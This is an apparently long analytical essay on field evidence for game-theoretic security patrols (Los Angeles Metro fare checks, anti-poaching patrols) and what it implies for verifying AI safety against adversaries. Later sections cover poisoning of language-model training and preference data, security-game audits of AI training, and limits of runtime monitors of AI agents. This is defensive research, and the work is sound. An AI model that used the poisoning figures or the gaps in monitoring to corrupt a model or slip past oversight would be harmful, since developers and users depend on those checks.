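The most detailed comparison comes from ticket inspections. The Los Angeles Metro had no gates to stop passengers without tickets, so the sheriff's department sent officers to check trains and stations. The TRUSTS system planned these patrols as a security game in which a rider pays only if the expected fine is at least the $1.50 fare.

The original schedules failed at the first delay, because an officer who stopped to write a citation could miss the next train, and the rest of the schedule then no longer applied. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports that interruptions affected four of five early trials. In its simulations with a 5 percent chance of delay, officers who abandoned the schedule after an interruption brought in 26.5 percent less revenue than officers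 with a plan for continuing.

The researchers therefore replaced the fixed schedule with a Markov decision process, a plan that gives the probability of each possible next action for every combination of place and time. After a delay, an officer's phone finds the combination closest to the officer's current place and time and draws a new schedule from there.

For 21 weekdays in July and August 2013, two-officer teams patrolled the 22-station Blue Line for up to two hours a day. They followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and random schedules on the other ten, without knowing which kind they were using. Both kinds could be adjusted for delays, because the sheriff's department didn't want to risk more failures with fixed schedules. Officers needed to adjust their schedules 34 times, for delays averaging 12 minutes. The trial shows that adjustable schedules were useful in practice, but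 only the simulations compare them with fixed ones.

Officers could also ask for a new schedule if they thought the current one sent them to a poor location. They did so on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones. The officers' own judgment therefore helped the random schedules somewhat.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic schedules | Random schedules |
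|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings, citations and arrests | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Share of checks that led to one of these | 16.0% | 15.7% |

The game-theoretic schedules caught 63 percent more people, a statistically significant difference. Nearly all the gain came from checking more passengers, since the share of checked passengers who were caught was almost the same. The schedules took account of passenger numbers and train times, so they sent officers to busier places. Always sending officers to the busiest stations might have worked as well in such a short trial. Delle Fave and colleagues had no time to test that rule, but they expected passengers to learn it eventually and avoid those stations.

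The trial could not test the assumption that riders learn the patrol probabilities and respond to them. Delle Fave and colleagues point out that riders could not have learned much from 21 short patrols. The game was zero-sum, so the equilibrium plan was also the maximin plan, and the trial in effect compared maximin with random patrols.

#### The exercise and the crime patrols

*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) adds two smaller Metro trials. In one, a counter-terrorism exercise, 80 officers in 23 teams protected ten stations. They followed schedules made by people for the first three-hour patrol and game-theoretic schedules for the second. Observers rated security at each station every half hour by agreeing or disagreeing with 12 statements. The game-theoretic schedules scored higher on 11 of them.

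The officers had practised for three hours before they received the game-theoretic schedules, and that practice could explain part of the improvement. The ratings also measure how secure a station seemed to an observer, not how likely an attack was to succeed.

The other trial used a model of opportunistic criminals, who decide whether to commit a crime when they see a chance and no officers nearby. Over two days of two-hour patrols, officers wrote five citations and made two arrests. The trial had no other schedule for comparison, so it showed only that officers could follow the plan.

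### Deterrence and displacement

Rangers can remove more snares without reducing poaching. *Game Theory on the Ground*, by Xu, Perrault and colleagues, cites an estimate by Jennifer Moore and colleagues that rangers remove only about 10 percent of snares. Suppose poachers set 1,000 snares and rangers remove 100. If better patrols raised the number removed to 150, 850 snares would remain instead of 900. If patrols instead deterred poachers so that they set only 900 snares, and rangers still removed 10 percent, 810 would remain. A modest deterrent effect can therefore protect more animals than a large improvement in snare removal.

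The number of snares that rangers find can't measure success by itself. It might fall because poachers have given up or because rangers are missing more snares.

Earlier studies had found little clear evidence of deterrence. Anthony Dancer compared changes in patrolling with changes in what patrols found at four protected areas and saw signs of deterrence at only one. Other researchers reported less poaching after heavier patrols but had not accounted for how hard rangers were searching during the later count.

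Xu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls for 2010 to 2016. They modelled the probability of finding poaching in a cell as

1 / [1 + exp(−(a + β × current effort + γ × past effort))],

where a is a separate baseline for each cell. The current-effort term accounts for how hard rangers are looking, and a negative γ means that rangers find less poaching after heavier patrols.

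The estimate of γ was negative for both parks and every period tested. In Queen Elizabeth, an extra 1.4 kilometres of patrolling in a cell over three months lowered the odds of a find in the next three months by about 7 percent. When Xu and colleagues compared whole years, an increase of one standard deviation in patrol effort lowered the odds by 26 percent.

Past finds had a larger effect than past effort, lowering the odds by between 9 and 40 percent. Xu and colleagues think this is because poachers rarely see rangers but do notice missing snares. Of 89,491 observations by patrols in Queen Elizabeth, only 111 were direct sightings of poachers. This explanation also casts doubt on the assumption in a Stackelberg security game that attackers know the coverage, since poachers who learn about patrols mainly from lost snares would have only a rough idea of it.

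The estimates are consistent with deterrence, but other explanations are possible. Rangers who remove snares leave fewer for the next patrol to find, even if poachers don't change their behaviour. The baselines could also create a false effect. Suppose rangers find snares in a cell in exactly one of seven years, by chance. The year after the find has no finds by definition, while any of the other years might have been the one with the find. A model fitted to many such cells could show a deterrent effect even if there were none.

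The study reports no standard errors for γ, which makes the precision of the estimates hard to judge. The yearly results for the two parks are also nearly identical, with the same coefficients for current effort (2.159) and past effort (−0.306), which would be surprising if the two sets of results came from separate data.

#### Did poachers move next door?

Xu and colleagues also conclude that patrols push poachers into nearby cells. They added a count of the poaching that rangers had previously found in the surrounding cells to their model, and the odds of finding poaching in a cell rose by 47 to 75 percent for each standard deviation increase in that count. However, the count doesn't measure how much rangers had patrolled the surrounding cells. If a group of poachers worked its way through an area, finds in one cell would predict later finds next door even if the patrols had no effect.

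Displacement remains plausible, and a planner who ignores it could overestimate the benefit of patrolling a hot spot. To measure it, researchers could raise patrol effort in randomly chosen areas and then search the areas around them equally hard for several seasons. The park trials randomized or equalized some aspects of patrols in advance, but they were too short and covered too few areas to track how poachers responded.

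### The $100 million claim

Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million, and name the deployments at Los Angeles airport, the Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard. They don't explain the calculation, but they cite two 2020 cost-benefit studies of security technologies and of research for the Coast Guard, one by Scott Farrow and Detlof von Winterfeldt and the other by von Winterfeldt and colleagues.

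The figure is therefore an economic estimate, not the result of a field trial. An analyst who estimates savings has to assume what an agency would have spent, or what attacks would have cost, without the software. Because the figure measures money, it also doesn't establish that fewer attacks took place. The Boston evaluation could document better patrols, but not prevented attacks.

### Attacker models in the field

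None of these trials compared a plan for a perfectly rational attacker with a plan for one who makes mistakes. The Malaysian patrols used SUQR but were compared with earlier patrols that did not come from a security game. The Metro ticket trial compared a plan for perfectly rational riders with random patrols. The tests in Queen Elizabeth, Murchison Falls and Srepok sent rangers to areas at different levels of predicted risk but did not test the patrol plans PAWS would have computed from those predictions.

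DOBSS, quantal response, MATCH and SUQR have been compared in the laboratory but not in the field. A fair field comparison would have to last long enough for attackers to notice the patrols and react, because the patrol plans are based on different assumptions about how attackers react. Delle Fave and colleagues proposed a trial of about a year on the Metro to measure how riders respond, but noted that security agencies usually avoid long experiments because they interfere with everyday work.

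## Lessons for modelling adversaries in AI safety verification

Each patrol plan's guarantee depends on an assumption about the attacker that no field trial has tested. Researchers who want to prove that an AI system is safe have a similar problem, because some people in its environment may try to make it fail.

### The guaranteed-safe approach

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of proposals that share three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its environment. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails, and either result holds only relative to the world model.

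Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of guarantee, partly because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely and then become less safe because other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. Like the attacker in a Stackelberg game, these drivers observe a policy and respond to it, so a safety record from before they adjusted can overstate how safe the car is now.

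For each state and action, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set with one distribution represents ordinary risk, while a larger set represents Knightian uncertainty, where the designers can't say how likely each distribution is.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggest listing each person's possible behaviours, without probabilities, and having the verifier check the specification against all of them. Attackers can be modelled in a similar way. In an example about translating computer code, the world model includes a threat model, which defines what an attacker can do but doesn't predict which attack will come.

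The proof doesn't cover behaviour outside the set, just as COBRA's protection didn't extend beyond its near-best targets.

#### The approach in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

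ARIA changed the direction of its Safeguarded AI programme in November 2025, explaining in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It now focuses first on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. The modelling and proof tools are still meant to handle ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty.

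Software is a good place to start because a proof can cover every input an attacker might send, so nobody has to predict which one the attacker will choose. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which formally verified components, including some on a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by test teams.

Proofs about AI agents are less advanced. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no method that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and compatible with useful work. Translations of safety rules from ordinary language into formal logic were usually well formed but often did not match what the rules meant. A proof based on a mistranslated rule can give false assurance even if the attacker model is right.

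### Three guarantees

A planner can guarantee a result against any attacker choice, against an attacker who makes the best choice given known payoffs, or on average under an attacker model fitted to data. The table shows a plan for each guarantee in the two-target game.

| Guarantee | Plan | Promised result | What must be true of the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every choice | Maximin, x = 0.75 | −1 | Can attack only A or B |
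| For the best choice | Equilibrium plan shifted to x = 0.41 | 0.36 | Has the assumed payoffs and never errs |
| On average | Quantal response plan, x = 0.57 | −0.48 | Chooses A and B as often as predicted |

All three also require that the defender's own payoffs are right and that the guard keeps to the schedule.

Maximin's guarantee holds for any attack on A or B, but not for an attack on something the planner left out. If the attacker finds an unguarded third target, for example, the defender's payoff could be −10. Formally verified software can fail in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

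The best-choice guarantee fails if the attacker targets A, either by mistake or because the assumed payoffs are wrong. One attack on A is enough to show that the prediction was wrong.

The average guarantee is harder to refute because the fitted model predicts that 7 percent of attacks will go to A, so a single attack there is consistent with it. If the true share were 17 percent, the defender would probably need to see several dozen attacks to notice. Parks have enough attacks for this, but the Coast Guard had none.

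### The price of model error

A short calculation shows how much an average guarantee loses when the attacker model is wrong. Let Dᵢ be the defender's expected result from an attack on target i under the chosen plan. Let pᵢ be the probability of that attack according to the model, and qᵢ the true probability. The total variation distance between the two is

δ = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|).

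This is the share of attacks that would have to move to a different target to turn the predicted pattern into the true one. Moving an attack changes the defender's result by at most the spread, the gap between the largest and smallest Dᵢ. Therefore

true expected result ≥ predicted result − δ × spread.

At x = 0.57, the defender expects −0.28 from an attack on B and −3.16 from an attack on A, so the spread is 2.88. If δ is 0.1, the defender's expected payoff falls by at most 0.29, from −0.48 to −0.77, which happens when 17 percent of attacks go to A instead of 7 percent. The plan remains better than maximin until δ reaches about 0.18.

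In this game, the spread is zero for maximin and 5.44 for the shifted equilibrium plan. The equilibrium plan is also based on a prediction of no attacks on A, which is likely to be far off. An attacker with λ = 0.76 would attack A 46 percent of the time, making δ 0.46 and the defender's result −2.15. In the laboratory game where every player should have chosen gate 2, only 11 percent did, so δ was 0.89.

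A planner can allow for the error by preparing for every attacker within a distance δ of the fitted model. With δ = 0.1, the best plan in the two-target game is about x = 0.60, which guarantees −0.75. Once δ reaches about 0.25, the best plan is maximin. The attackers within that distance form a set of probability distributions, which a guaranteed-safe world model can represent directly.

#### The error under a new plan

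The δ in the formula is the error under the plan the defender adopts, and it may be much larger than the error on the data used to fit the model. For example, the two SUQR attackers behaved identically at x = 0.40, so a planner who mistook one for the other would see no error at that coverage but would face a δ of 0.37 at x = 0.57.

World models that AI systems use for planning raise the same concern. Yu's review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety, since errors can carry into decisions and persist when the model is updated. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic, citing research in which systems learned simplified world models with a measurable error. To use such a measurement against an attacker, a verifier would need to know that the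 measurement still holds after the attacker responds to the new system.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for systems that act over many steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in that model for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this bound falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps. An attacker who looks for situations where the model is wrong can also make errors far more frequent than in ordinary use.

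### Where the comparison with patrols breaks down

#### Averages and catastrophes

In planning its patrols, the Coast Guard accepted a lower guaranteed payoff in return for a higher expected one, which is reasonable if good results can make up for bad ones. A safety specification may limit the probability of a single disastrous outcome rather than aim for a better average.

Suppose the specification for the two-target game is that an attack must have at most a 1 percent chance of destroying the fuel depot at A. The table shows that chance under different plans.

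| Plan | x | Chance if the fitted model is right | Chance if the attacker always chooses A | Defender's result from an attack on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium plan, shifted | 0.41 | 27% | 59% | 0.36 |
| Quantal response | 0.57 | 3% | 43% | −0.28 |
| Maximin | 0.75 | 0.1% | 25% | −1 |
| Protect the depot first | 0.99 | Below 0.001% | 1% | −1.96 |

Only the last plan meets the limit whatever the attacker does, and it leaves B almost unguarded. Maximin doesn't guarantee this because it protects the defender's average result against the worst choice of target, but still leaves A unguarded a quarter of the time. It meets the limit if the fitted model is right, but not if the share of attacks on A is about four percentage points higher than predicted.

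A stricter limit requires more accuracy than behavioural data can provide. When the outcome is either safe or unsafe, the spread is 1, and a model error of δ can raise the probability of harm by up to δ. To show with 95 percent confidence that attackers take some action less than once in a million attempts, a researcher would need about three million independent attempts in which nobody took it. The largest experiment on MATCH had 8,823 games. Even three million attempts would be evidence only about attackers like those in the data.

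#### Attackers with new tools

Future attackers may have abilities that past attackers lacked. ARIA had hypothesised that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, but reports that the rapid progress of frontier AI disproved this. An attacker model fitted to attacks from before such tools existed could fail to predict attacks on targets that were previously too difficult.

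In the two-target game, suppose a new tool raises the attacker's reward for an unguarded attack on A from 4 to 10. With λ = 0.76 and x = 0.57, the share of attacks on A rises from 7 to 35 percent, and the defender's result falls from −0.48 to −1.29. Under the shifted equilibrium plan, a perfectly rational attacker now chooses A and the defender gets −5.08, while the maximin plan still gives −1.

#### Attackers who mislead the learner

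An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can also imitate a different type of attacker. Suppose an attacker in the two-target game convinces the defender that the game is zero-sum. The defender moves to x = 0.75, where a zero-sum attacker would be indifferent between the targets, so attacking B every time doesn't reveal the deception. The real attacker now expects 5 from B instead of 0.80, while the defender expects −1 instead of 0.40.

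AI developers face a more direct version of this problem because they train models on data that strangers can write. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which about 250 poisoned examples in the initial training data were enough to compromise a model, even as models and datasets grew. In later training, poisoning 1 to 5 percent of the human preference data noticeably changed a model's outputs.

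### Security games for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose using security games at three stages of an AI system's life. During training, auditors choose which contributions to check for poisoning. Before release, an organization divides its reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law. After release, a company decides which model to assign to each task, given that some are cheaper and others more reliable. In the last two cases, the "attacker" may be a person looking for weak spots or a way of representing the worst possible failure.

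The training proposal aims to deter attackers as well as catch them. Suppose an auditor can recognize poisoned examples and checks a random 1 percent of the data. If the data contains 250 poisoned examples, the auditor has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one, but about 247 will remain. Because the audit removes so few, its value depends on whether the contributor fears being caught. The auditor therefore needs to know the attacker's payoffs, much as the airport police did.

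Attackers are unlikely to know the exact audit probabilities. Kim and colleagues argue that it is cautious to assume they do, because a policy that withstands partial leaks should also work in milder conditions. This is true of zero-sum games but can fail in others. Suppose an attacker in the two-target game sees only five patrols and takes the observed frequencies at face value. At x = 0.41, there is a 32 percent chance that the guard was at A no more than once. The attacker would then choose A, which a fully informed attacker would avoid. Even if the attacker breaks every tie in the defender's favour, the defender's average payoff drops from 0.36 to −1.38.

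Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of attacker model is unresolved. They ask what guarantees are possible against attackers weaker than the perfectly rational one usually assumed. They describe learning attacker models from scarce data, such as logs of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, as an open challenge. Planners would also have to focus on rare, severe failures instead of average error, and estimate payoffs that may change quickly after release. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

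#### A growing list of attacks

Patrol games start from a fixed list of targets, but new features can create new ways to attack an AI system. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies whether repeated testing and repair can keep up with these new attacks.

A finite set of attacks will eventually be fully covered if every unresolved attack always has at least some positive minimum chance, ε, of being discovered in the next round, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With N attacks, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. For 1,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each one in any round, about 990 rounds are enough to cover them all with 95 percent probability.

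Blocking every attack takes far fewer rounds of testing when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. Suppose testers sample one of 100 attacks at random each round. If each repair blocks only the sampled attack, blocking all 100 takes an average of 519 rounds. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks the sampled attack's whole family, the average is 29.

The result is weaker if the set keeps growing. Suppose two new attacks become possible each round, and testers repair one per round in order of appearance. They eventually repair every attack, but the backlog grows by one each round. An attacker needs only one unrepaired attack, so repairing every attack eventually doesn't make the system safe at any particular time.

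Majumdar and Chavan also ask how much a defender must spend to make attacking unprofitable. In their model, a perfectly rational attacker gives up if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ vr / c,

where v is the attacker's gain per unit of time that an exploit works, r is the speed of the attacker's search per unit of effort, and c is the cost of that effort. With their example values of v = 4, r = 1 and c = 1, discovery and repair rates of 2 each are just enough.

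This guarantee holds only if the attacker makes the best choice at the assumed cost. If new tools halve the cost of an attack, the same defences no longer deter the attacker, who succeeds 29 percent of the time. Even at the original cost, an attacker who ignores the poor odds and puts in one unit of effort succeeds a third of the time. The example values don't come from data on real attacks.

#### Audits that prepare for the worst tie

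*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) examines how an agency should check people who might lie to obtain benefits or credit. It doesn't study AI systems, but the agency's position resembles that of Kim and colleagues' auditors. The agency commits to an audit rate for each type of claim, and applicants then decide whether to lie. When applicants have several equally good options, the agency plans for the one that is worst for it.

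In one of their examples, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4, so lying is profitable if the agency audits fewer than a quarter of those claims. As the audit rate falls toward 25 percent from above, everyone tells the truth and the agency's result approaches 1.875 per applicant. At exactly 25 percent, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and if they all lie the result is 0.25. No audit rate is optimal, for the same reason that the two-target game has no weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

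In this example, however, a safety margin lowers the agency's payoff very little. With an audit rate of 30 percent, the agency still gets 1.85, and applicants lose 0.20 on average by lying. Das and colleagues' guarantee holds even if indifferent applicants choose what is worst for the agency, but it doesn't cover applicants who lie when honesty would be better for them. The margin provides some protection against such applicants beyond the guarantee.

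### Choosing between worst-case and behavioural models

Worst-case models are the better choice when a single failure would be catastrophic. Researchers will rarely have enough data to bound the probability of a catastrophic attack, and an attacker with new tools or a reason to deceive can make the data misleading. A guarantee that holds whichever attack the adversary chooses avoids these problems, provided that the list of possible attacks is complete. Verifiers can come closest to a complete list in systems with well-defined interfaces, which is one reason to begin with software.

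A perfectly rational attacker is not always the most damaging one, so a verifier who checks only that attacker can miss the worst case. Rahman and colleagues computed the best result a defender could achieve on an eight-machine network against attackers with different values of λ. The result was −47.34 at λ = 0.1 and approached −48.94 for a perfectly rational attacker, but the lowest in the comparison was −51.19, against a moderately error-prone attacker with λ = 0.5.

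The main argument for behavioural models is that worst-case guarantees can be impractical or impossible to obtain. If a self-driving car's world model allows pedestrians to do anything, one of them can always step out too late for the car to stop, so no moving car can be verified as safe. Auditors with limited time also have to decide which areas to check first. In laboratory experiments, planning for the attacker's likely mistakes gave the defender significantly better results than maximin in all seven payoff tables.

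That evidence supports using behavioural models to improve average results, but it gives little reason to rely on them to set a safety limit. SUQR's advantage over MATCH shrank against intelligence experts, and the range of λ used in Boston came from expert judgment. In the two-target game, MATCH did nearly as well as quantal response without estimating λ.

A planner can combine the two by first setting a worst-case limit, then using the behavioural model only to choose among the plans that meet it. Suppose an attack on the depot must never have more than a 30 percent chance of success. The defender must then guard A at least 70 percent of the time. Of the remaining plans, x = 0.70 is best against an attacker with λ = 0.76, giving −0.81 instead of maximin's −1. If the model of the attacker is wrong, the average result may fall, but the limit still holds.

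Dalrymple and colleagues outline a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. The main system has to meet a full specification in a defined set of scenarios, with models of other road users that engineers may partly learn from data. Monitors check whether the assumptions hold while the car is driving. If the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over and meets a smaller set of essential safety rules under weaker assumptions.

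The backup helps only if the monitor detects the problem in time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies runtime monitoring as the most mature method for AI agents and the only one already in commercial use, but the guarantees from monitoring cover only one or a few steps. If an attacker's first unexpected move causes the harm, the monitor has no time to act.
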